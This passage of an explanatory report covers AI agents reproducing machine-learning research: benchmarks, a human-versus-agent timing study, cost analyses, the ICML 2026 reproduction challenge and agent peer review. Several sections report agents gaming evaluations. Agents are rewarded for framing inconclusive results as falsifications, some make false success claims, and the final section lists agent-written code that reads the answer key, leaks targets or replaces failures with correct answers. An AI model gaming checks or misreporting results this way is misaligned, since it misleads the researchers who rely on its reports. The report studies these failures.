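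Nobody appears to have repeated this baseline with new participants. In June 2026, Alizadeh and colleagues still cited it to compare agents (27%) with experts (41%), although o1 was by then several generations old.

### Claims to have beaten the experts

Some later systems have outscored the experts, but only on code. *DeepCode* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the University of Hong Kong that works in stages, much like PaperCoder. To make new files fit with the finished ones, it keeps short summaries of the finished files instead of rereading them all. On the three papers from the human baseline, DeepCode averaged 75.9%, compared with 72.4% for the experts.

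DeepCode was tested on the Code-Dev version of the benchmark, which grades only code. The experts scored 72.4% for code and 41.4% on the whole rubric. The introduction to *DeepCode* gives 72.4% as the experts' replication score, so readers could easily conclude that the system reproduced more of each paper than the experts did.

The result is still impressive as a comparison of code, because DeepCode's average was higher than the score of the best human attempts. But the lead of 3.5 points is smaller than the margin of 4.5 points that Li and colleagues report for their own score, and the judge was o3-mini, which had been least accurate on code. The experts also had to get their experiments running and match the paper's results, so they spent some of their 48 hours on work that this comparison doesn't measure.

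The design of the system helped. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepCode scored 85% on a set of five papers and Claude Code scored 59%. When DeepCode's developers replaced its summaries with a rule that dropped the oldest messages, scores on three papers fell from 70–92% to 33–43% because the model had lost definitions that later files depended on.

*DeepRepro* (2026) describes a newer system that also beats the experts' code score on the papers it shares with the baseline. The system takes 1 to 1.5 hours per paper, while DeepCode takes nearly two. General agents have also passed the experts' 72.4%, scoring 80% to 93% on Code-Dev across all 20 papers in August 2026. Agents can therefore almost certainly write more of the code that a PaperBench rubric requires than the experts did in 2025, in a small fraction of the time.

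It is unknown whether these agents would also beat the experts at running experiments and matching results, because no developer has published a recent score on the full benchmark for these papers. The human scores already exist, so a test wouldn't need new participants. Three runs on each of the three papers would cost about $4,200 at o1's 2025 prices, at $400 per run plus $66 for grading.

### People with and without an agent

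Nadgir and colleagues tested a more common situation, in which a person reruns released code and can ask an agent for help. They chose ten award-winning machine learning papers and ten social science papers, all with public code and data, and picked one result from each to reproduce. These results ranged from the number of conversations in a dataset to the error of a forecasting model.

Five evaluators, all with a master's degree in data science, each attempted ten papers, five with an agent and five alone. This made 50 sessions, each limited to three hours. The papers, the use of the agent and the working order were assigned at random. Every paper had at least one session with the agent and one without, and nobody evaluated a paper they had seen during the selection.

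In the assisted sessions, the evaluators used GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI at its highest reasoning setting. The agent ran commands without asking for approval, but had instructions to stop and consult the person after two or three failed attempts to fix the same error. In the manual sessions, evaluators could search the web but couldn't use generative AI, including the AI summaries in search results.

Some papers take longer than others and some people work faster than others. To separate these differences from the effect of the agent, Nadgir and colleagues fitted the model

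log(duration) = constant + *b* × manual + paper effect + evaluator effect + noise

where "manual" is 1 for a session without the agent and 0 for a session with it. They estimated *b* at 0.7485. Because the model uses logarithms, this means that a manual session lasted

e^0.7485 ≈ 2.11

times as long as an assisted one. The standard error of *b* is 0.092. With only five evaluators, that gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 2.8 times, so the size of the speedup is uncertain but its direction is fairly clear.

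The true ratio is probably higher than 2.11, because the model treats sessions that reached the three-hour limit as if they had finished then. Five of the 25 manual sessions reached the limit, and none of the assisted sessions did.

After the evaluator started it, the agent completed 19 of the 25 assisted sessions without further help. When people stepped in, the problem was often a decision about the experiment. One evaluator had to point out that the agent was using the wrong sample of the data, and another that it was using the repository's hyperparameters instead of the paper's. In a third session, the agent worked out that training 40 models would take more than ten days and asked what to do. The evaluator and the agent agreed to test the authors' trained weights instead.

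The agent had a much weaker effect on whether people recovered the target result:

| Outcome | With the agent | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 15 | 11 |
| Within tolerance | 3 | 4 |
| Failed | 7 | 10 |

The success rate was 72% with the agent and 60% without it, a difference that chance could easily produce with 25 sessions on each side. Five of the ten failed manual sessions ran out of time. Of the 20 manual sessions that finished, 15 (75%) succeeded. The agent helped people reach an answer sooner, but there is no sign that the answer was more likely to match the paper.

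### Where the agent helped

After each assisted session, the evaluators marked the steps where the agent had been useful. They marked setting up the environment in all 25 sessions, running the code in 23, finding the main scripts in 20, and going through the README and related files in 19. They marked debugging in 14, though not every session had errors to fix, and interpreting intermediate results in only six.

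Nadgir and colleagues also found that the agent at least partly resolved 112 of the 114 blockers it met (98%), while people resolved 49 of 60 (82%). The agent met more blockers partly because it worked in a bare command line. For example, it lacked a tool for reading PDFs and mistook a slow installation for a frozen one. It also fully repaired missing or broken files in four papers where people could not.

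In 39 cases, a person and the agent met the same type of blocker in the same paper. The agent recovered better in 11, the person in six, and they did equally well in 22. If neither had a real advantage, a split at least as uneven as 11 to six would still occur about a third of the time.

There are other reasons for some caution about the blocker counts. The researchers used Codex with GPT-5.4 to extract them from the session logs, so the model that did the work also helped determine what counted as an obstacle and whether it had been overcome. They also describe this as a comparison with the agent-only runs, which would exclude the sessions where the agent needed human help. The evaluators' own notes are less favorable to the agent. They recorded 30 substantial blockers in the assisted sessions, far fewer than the 122 in the logs, but 10 of the 30 required a person to intervene.

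### How far to trust the speedup

All five evaluators co-authored the study. They knew when they had the agent and may have hoped or expected that it would help. Someone who expects to be slow without an agent might unintentionally search less hard for a solution. Nadgir and colleagues acknowledge this risk and published the session logs so that others can look for signs of it.

No one independently established what each paper's code should produce. The evaluators compared their results with the published numbers, so a failure could come from the person, the agent or the paper. If someone found that the code for a result was missing, the session counted as a failure, even though that conclusion may have been correct.

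The choice of papers also limits the findings. Award-winning papers may be better documented than most. The researchers kept only those whose experiments they expected to finish within 45 minutes, and they excluded papers that lacked trained weights the experiment needed. An agent can't shorten a three-day training run, so the speedup in total time would probably be smaller for experiments that require retraining.

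The study measured how long each session lasted, including the time the agent worked alone, rather than how long a person spent working. An evaluator who did something else while the agent ran would have saved much more than half of their own effort. In the 19 sessions without any intervention, a person only had to start the agent and check its work.

The manual sessions were also a weak baseline because they excluded AI entirely. The experts in the PaperBench baseline could already consult ChatGPT in 2025. The speedup over people who have a chatbot but no agent might well be less than 2.11. People who do the work by hand also learn how the code and data fit together, which may be the main reason for reproducing a paper.

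### What an attempt costs

The cost of an attempt depends mainly on how much computing it needs and how long the agent works. For RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues added the price of the text that each agent read and wrote to the price of its GPU time, at $2 per H100-hour. The 396 attempts that got started cost $4,835, so the average was

$4,835 / 396 = $12.21

per attempt. The judge confirmed 73 reproductions, and dividing by that number instead gives

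$4,835 / 73 ≈ $66

per confirmed reproduction. GPU time made up 78% of the total, or about $9.50 per attempt, and the models themselves cost less than $3. Neither figure includes the cost of grading.

Using a weaker agent saved little. Salunkhe and colleagues report the share of the available GPU time that each agent used, which makes it possible to work out the GPU cost of each success:

| Agent | GPU cost, 100 papers | Confirmed reproductions | GPU cost per reproduction |
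|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | $1,337 | 27 | $50 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | $1,113 | 23 | $48 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | $796 | 13 | $61 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | $531 | 10 | $53 |

MiniMax-M2.7 used less than half as much GPU time as DeepSeek-V4-Flash but succeeded much less often, so the two models used about the same amount of GPU time per success.

Rerunning code that needs little computing is cheaper. The public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists what each agent spent on the benchmark's 45 hardest tasks in fees for the use of the model. These are some of its entries, with the cost of each solved task worked out from them:

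| Model and scaffold | Cost of 45 tasks | Solved | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, CORE-Agent | $412 | 23 | $17.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, CORE-Agent | $169 | 19 | $8.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code | $87 | 35 | $2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | $68 | 28 | $2.44 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, CORE-Agent | $13 | 9 | $1.39 |

The actual costs may have been lower, because the leaderboard's figures don't include the discounts that companies give when a model rereads the same text. Its scores also date from before the grading was corrected.

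Opus 4.5 cost half as much in Claude Code as in CORE-Agent and solved nearly twice as many tasks, so the scaffold affects the cost as well as the score. DeepSeek V3.1 was the cheapest per solved task but failed on 36 of the 45. This makes it a poor choice for someone who needs to reproduce one particular paper, since further attempts may also fail.

On the corrected version of the benchmark, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting both solved 38 of 39 tasks, but Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less.

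Rebuilding a whole paper from its text was far more expensive in 2025. Starace and colleagues estimate that a 12-hour PaperBench attempt by o1 cost $400 in fees, or $8,000 for all 20 papers. Grading added $66 per paper. At these prices, testing one agent with three runs per paper, as they did in their main experiment, would cost about $28,000.

Starace and colleagues expected Code-Dev to halve the cost of o1's attempts, to about $200 per paper, and to reduce the cost of grading to $10. The specialised systems cost even less. *DeepRepro* reports about $10 per paper for both DeepRepro and DeepCode, or $12.50 with DeepRepro's more thorough planning mode.

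A person costs much more than any of these agents. Starace and colleagues assume a rate of $100 an hour for expert graders. At that rate, a 48-hour human attempt would cost $4,800, 12 times as much as o1's 12-hour run. This overstates the labour, since some of those hours were unattended computing, but it leaves out the two attempts at each paper that the researchers stopped after a week.

### When checking costs more than the attempt

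Someone also has to find out whether an attempt succeeded. For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues compared several ways of grading one attempt:

| Grader | Cost per attempt | Agreement with human grades (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | $66 | 0.83 |
| o1 | $830 | 0.84 |
| An expert, 12 hours at $100 an hour | $1,200 | Taken as correct |

An attempt by o1 cost $400. Grading it would cost twice that with o1 and three times that by hand, so grading is a small part of the total cost only with the cheaper judge. The researchers tried having the judge grade whole branches of the rubric at once instead of grading each leaf separately. In one test this cut the cost to a tenth with little loss of accuracy, but in other cases it worked badly.

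The balance tips sooner when the attempt itself is cheap. Suppose that a person who earns $60 an hour spends 30 minutes checking each RECLAIM attempt, reading the logs and recomputing the result. Each check costs $30, more than twice the $12.21 that the attempt cost. The cost of a confirmed reproduction is the cost of one attempt and its check, divided by the success rate:

($12.21 + $30) / (73/396) ≈ $229

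Human checking therefore more than triples the $66. At this wage, checking costs more than the attempt after about 12 minutes. For a CORE-Bench task run by Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, which costs $1.94 on average, this takes two minutes.

Checking only the attempts that the agent reports as successful would be cheaper. RECLAIM's agents claimed 128 reproductions, and checking those would cost $3,840, for a total of $8,675. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash didn't claim at least eight of its successes, so the checker would find at most 65 of the 73, at a cost of at least $133 per success found. At least 63 of the checks, costing $1,890, would be of false claims. An agent that reported its results accurately would therefore save a good deal of money even if it reproduced no more papers.

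Agents still save money on rerunning a paper, even when a person checks the work carefully. If a paper takes a person 100 minutes alone, the labour costs $100 at $60 an hour. If the speedup of 2.11 holds, an assisted session takes about 47 minutes and costs $47 in labour, plus probably a few dollars for the model. If the person leaves the agent to work and returns for a 30-minute check, the labour costs about $30.

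## Reproducing a whole conference with agents

Most of the tests described so far used 100 papers or fewer, which researchers chose partly because an agent could feasibly reproduce them. In July 2026, two projects tested agents on a large part of one conference, ICML 2026. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, and alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, ran an open challenge in which anyone could have an agent reproduce an accepted paper. SAI, a company that reviews research, used its own agents to audit the 168 papers the conference selected for talks, called orals.

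From July 15 to August 2, 1,221 participants in the challenge published 6,816 attempts to reproduce 2,226 ICML papers, according to the organisers' account, Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. That is about 35% of the 6,352 papers ICML accepted that year, a total given by 陈 (2026) in *ICML 精选 Spotlight Poster 汇总*. Abid also counts 35,908 claims, which would come to about 16 per paper. The two leading participants tested only five or six claims per paper, so the total probably counts a claim once for every team that tested it, or includes papers that nobody attempted.

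### What participants published

Participants had to publish each attempt as a logbook, a public record that other people and other agents can read. The instructions for agents, Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, required three parts:

- A summary, with a table comparing the attempt with a full replication in scope, hardware, computing time, cost and outcome.
- A page for each major claim, with the exact commands, their output and how long they ran.
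- The agent's working folder, including scripts, settings, logs and intermediate files, so that someone else could run it again.

An agent had to attempt the paper even if no code had been released. Only participants who wanted one of two special prizes had to provide the full record of the agent's session. Without that record, a logbook contains only the runs the agent chose to log, so a reader can't tell how many others it tried first.

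A commenter on a post by ProCreations, who came second, rebuilt the leaderboard from its public data and found that a single language model, GLM-5.2, had judged every logbook. The model gave a verdict on each claim. Under the rules that Hugging Face (2026) published, a full reproduction or full falsification earned two points, a reproduction at "toy" scale earned one, and anything else earned none.

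Both full verdicts are worth two points, which removes the usual incentive to conclude that a paper is right. But it also gives agents an incentive to present inconclusive results as falsifications. An agent whose small experiment misses the published number gets two points if the judge accepts this as a falsification, but nothing if the judge calls it inconclusive.

### What twenty dollars of computing could test

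The first 750 participants to apply each received $20 in computing credit, as Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) had promised. The credits ran out within two days, according to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026).

At the $2 per H100-hour that Salunkhe and colleagues assumed for RECLAIM, the $20 credit buys ten hours. That would cover two average RECLAIM reruns, but not one average retraining. The credits totaled $15,000, or about $2.20 per logbook. Participants could also spend their own money, but anyone relying on the credit had good reason to choose claims that need little computing, such as theorems that a short calculation can test.

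But the rules required agents to run an experiment of substantial size whenever feasible, and allowed a toy version only if the real one was unavailable or out of reach. Agents could still replace a closed commercial model with a similar open one and claim a full reproduction, as long as the model wasn't the paper's own contribution and the logbook documented the change. Such a substitution is a sensible way to test whether a method helps, but a "verified" verdict may then apply to a different model from the one in the paper.

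Some toy experiments tested almost nothing in the original papers. AgentSelect introduces a benchmark for recommending a suitable AI agent in response to a written request. JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, gave five mathematics problems to a small Claude model, which solved four. That score is no evidence about recommending agents, but JIghomena estimated that the experiment would earn toy-scale points for five claims.

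The leaders had very few toy results. The winner on points had 363 logbooks, about 19 for each day of the challenge, and earned 3,863 of a possible 3,882 points. Only three of the winner's 1,941 claims got a toy verdict, compared with 43 of ProCreations' 1,942. At that pace, the two must have chosen mostly small experiments, or the judge must have accepted some reduced ones as full. Many of the experiments that Tang, another participant, lists are small, including checks of formulas on an ordinary processor and benchmarks that only require running a finished model.

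### What the challenge found

| Outcome | Papers | Share of the 2,226 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one verified claim | about 1,135 | 51% |
| Fully reproduced | 266 | 12% |
| At least one falsified or contested claim | about 510 | 23% |
| Conflicting results from different teams | 242 | 11% |

The categories overlap because a paper can have both verified and falsified claims. Abid attributes many of the remaining inconclusive cases to limited-scale tests and missing artifacts.

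The 51% includes every paper with at least one verified claim, so it can be much higher than the success rate for individual claims. If each claim independently had a 13% chance of verification, about half of all papers with five claims would count. Repeated attempts by different teams give a paper more chances to count. The 12% is closer to what most people mean by reproducing a paper, but it may depend heavily on one person. The winner had 171 unverified claims across 363 logbooks, so in at least 192 logbooks every claim that the judge graded was verified. Unless Abid's count also excludes papers on which teams disagreed, that one participant could account for most of the 266.

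Neither percentage applies to ICML as a whole, because participants chose which papers to attempt. Nobody attempted 4,126 of the papers, possibly because they looked too expensive or too hard.

Some of the errors agents reported were real. Abid lists a flawed theorem about robustness, a loss function (the quantity that training tries to reduce) that differed between the theory and the code, and an evaluation distorted by padding tokens. A program that processes several sentences at once usually pads the shorter ones with meaningless tokens so that all have the same length, and the scoring code has to ignore these tokens. Suppose a sentence has 10 real tokens and 30 padding tokens, and the model gets five of the real ones right, for an accuracy of 50%. If the code also counts the padding, which the model can easily predict, the score becomes 35 out of 40, or 87.5%. Rerunning the original code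 would produce the same inflated score, so it would not reveal the mistake.

The organisers contacted authors, who confirmed several of the findings and began corrections. Further review found that some of the other claimed falsifications were wrong, but the leaderboard won't show this because Hugging Face froze all verdicts at the deadline.

### Two teams, opposite verdicts

The commenter on ProCreations' post also counted disagreements. In 240 papers (close to Abid's 242), 405 identically worded claims were marked "verified" in at least one logbook and "falsified" in another. Another agent had verified more than half (142) of the 267 claims that ProCreations marked "falsified".

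One of these disagreements concerns *Balancing Learning Rates Across Layers*, a theoretical paper about how fast the different layers of a neural network should learn. Its Corollary 5.6 covers values of a quantity α up to and including 2/3. ProCreations tested α = 2/3 in networks of 60 different widths. The balanced point that the corollary describes was a local maximum in every case, which contradicts the corollary, and the judge marked the claim as falsified. Another participant, AceVikings, tested four smaller values of α, from 0.1 to 0.5, at three widths, and the corollary held. It failed at α = 0.66, but AceVikings attributed this to slow convergence, meaning that the predicted behaviour would appear only in wider networks. The judge marked the same claim as verified.

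Both verdicts reasonably describe the evidence in their logbooks, but as the commenter puts it, the verdict "describes the logbook, not the paper". ProCreations' experiment is more informative because a single counterexample refutes a general statement. But if the corollary is about the limit of very wide networks, as AceVikings' explanation implies, testing a finite set of widths can't settle whether it holds, and someone has to check the proof.

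A simple calculation suggests why falsifications need a second look even when agents are fairly accurate. Suppose that 5% of published claims are false, that an agent detects a false claim 80% of the time, and that it wrongly rejects a true claim 5% of the time. The share of its falsifications that are correct is

(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 46%

so more than half would be mistakes. If a second agent makes its errors independently and also rejects the claim, the figure rises to 93%. Two agents that use the same model, or that both run the same broken script, don't make independent errors, so their agreement is worth less than this.

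### SAI's audit of the orals

SAI covered all 168 orals that ICML had chosen from 23,918 submissions, so it could not select only the papers that were easy to reproduce. Chenhao Tan, an associate professor at the University of Chicago, co-founded SAI. The company sells research reviews, so it benefits commercially if people believe that ordinary peer review misses a lot.

The fullest press account is *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. SAI's system reads a paper, downloads the code, models and data, runs the experiments and compares the results with the paper claim by claim. Only 104 of the orals had open code, but SAI completed 105 reproductions, and 机器之心 does not explain the difference. In the median paper, the system reproduced 28% to 30% of the claims, depending on the minimum number of checkable claims required to include a paper.

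SAI reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in only eight. 机器之心 gives these counts out of 105 papers. Another Chinese report, *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026), gives them out of the 92 orals with at least five checkable claims. Both could be right only if none of the other 13 papers passed 40%, which is unlikely because about a third of papers did. The correct denominator is probably 92, since a percentage of claims means little for a paper that has only one or two. The choice makes little difference, as eight papers are 8.7% of 92 and 7.6% of 105.

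程 also reports that the other 58 of the 92 papers could not be reproduced. That is too strong, since a paper falls into this group even if SAI reproduced 40% of its claims.

The scores are low partly because some experiments never ran properly. When SAI excluded experiments that its system had not started, had stopped early or could not fit on its hardware, the median score rose from about 30% to between 42% and 50%. The remaining failures include code that crashed, missing files, incomplete instructions and results that disagreed with the paper. Incomplete code is not limited to ICML orals, since Iversen and colleagues also found it in their audit of NeurIPS papers. But an agent's own mistakes would also lower SAI's scores, so a low score alone doesn't show whether the paper's code or the agent was at fault.

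机器之心 describes two findings that are more convincing than the totals. One paper's main selling point was that its method trains only 0.77% of a model's weights, but in the released version, training had changed 6.31%, about eight times as many. Another paper has a table of scores given by a judge model, but the released code contains neither that model nor any script to calculate the scores.

### What the $8,900 covers

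According to 机器之心, SAI estimated that fully rerunning the experiments in an oral paper would cost a median of about $8,900 at Google Cloud's public on-demand prices. That figure is not what SAI spent on its audit or what it charges for a review.

Costs also vary widely around the median. Full reruns of 17 of the 105 papers would cost more than $100,000 each, and the most expensive would cost nearly $2.2 million. Together, these 17 reruns would cost at least $3.7 million.

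An average RECLAIM attempt cost $12.21, about 1/700 of SAI's median, mainly because it covered one small experiment rather than the whole paper. Google's on-demand prices are also higher than many laboratories pay. Someone who wants some evidence about a paper before building on it can often get it for about $12, but fully confirming a typical oral paper costs thousands of dollars even when the code works.

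A challenge participant's $20 credit would have covered about 0.2% of the cost of the median rerun. Few participants can have repeated such expensive experiments in full, so many of the challenge's verdicts must come from small parts of the original experiments or from papers that were unusually cheap to test.

### How to read a failed reproduction

A failed reproduction can mean that the paper is wrong, something is missing, the experiment was too small, or the agent made a mistake. The log usually contains enough evidence to narrow down the cause.

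Missing artifacts are the easiest to recognise. Four of the orals depend on models that their providers have since withdrawn, so nobody can repeat those experiments exactly. The right verdict is that the claim can no longer be tested, though it may well be true. The table with the missing judge model is similar, except that the authors could still supply the model. An audit also can't catch mistakes in unreleased code, so authors who release nothing may look better than those who release flawed code.

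A reduced experiment can hide a real improvement or make a false claim look right. The confirmed problems in Abid's account include counterexamples that appear only after a delay, so short experiments had missed them. If an algorithm is supposed to remain stable forever but breaks down at step 50,000, a run of 1,000 steps will appear to confirm the claim. The comparison table in each logbook's summary is therefore the first thing to read, because it shows the sizes of the experiment and the original side by side.

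Agent errors are harder to spot because the agent often explains the bad result as a discovery. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a study in which AI agents did their own research and plotted what they took to be a collapse in a model's ability to improve itself. The plot actually showed thousands of rate-limit errors, which a provider returns instead of the model's answer when a program makes too many requests. Reading a few of the raw outputs behind a surprising number will catch this kind of mistake, and so will running the paper's baseline, which would have shown the same collapse.

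The agents in that study also tended to overinterpret weak evidence. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, they treated this as proof that there was no effect. An agent that makes the same mistake in a reproduction would call a claim false when its experiment was too small to detect the improvement.

That leaves cases where the paper itself is at fault. The most reliable evidence is usually something another person can check without repeating the experiment, such as a counterexample to a theorem, a count of the trained weights, or a line of code that contradicts a formula. Even then, there may be an innocent explanation. The model released with the paper that reported 0.77% may be the wrong version, in which case the published result could still be correct. A number that fails to match is much weaker evidence, and 程 rightly warns against treating it as a sign of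 fraud.

### Checkers that run code and checkers that only read

If agents produce thousands of reproductions, other agents will probably have to do much of the checking. The study Maier describes, led by researchers at alphaXiv and published in November 2026, provides the broadest evidence so far on how well they do this. Over 12 weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, mostly experiments on small open language models, and reviewed each other's work. About two thirds of the agents used Claude models.

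In the final week, one laboratory's agents founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. Its referees read only the text of a submission. In one test, they found the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions openly mentioned the limitation. The agent that edited the journal concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". Their objections were almost uninformative: if half of all drafts are broken, a draft that receives such an objection has an 11/21, or 52%, chance of being broken.

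Looking at the code worked much better. When the referees were unavailable because the laboratory had run out of credit, the editor read the code of three submissions instead. Within 15 minutes it found a serious problem in each:

- A program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- A prompt gave the model the functions that it was supposed to discover.
- A script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

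After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission and found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%. The result was no longer statistically significant, and the agent withdrew the paper.

Running code also showed which objections mattered. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the submitted data. Criticisms that referees had called major overturned a study's main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases (49%), compared with 24 of 120 (20%) for minor ones. The referees' ratings were thus only a rough guide to which criticisms would change a conclusion.

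Reading alone can still catch mistakes visible on the page, such as wrong formulas, but not leaked test answers, which appear only in the code or the data. 程 describes a GPT-5 system from late 2025 that searches papers for objective errors, more than half of them in mathematics and formulas. About 83% of the errors it reports are real, but it misses around 40% of those that exist.

The agents' audits were also most reliable on a narrow task. When they recalculated a study's headline findings from its saved output files, they reproduced every claim they tested. This confirms that the reported findings match the saved outputs, but those outputs may come from a faulty experiment. For example, the script that replaced failed attempts with correct answers would have left a consistent set of files.
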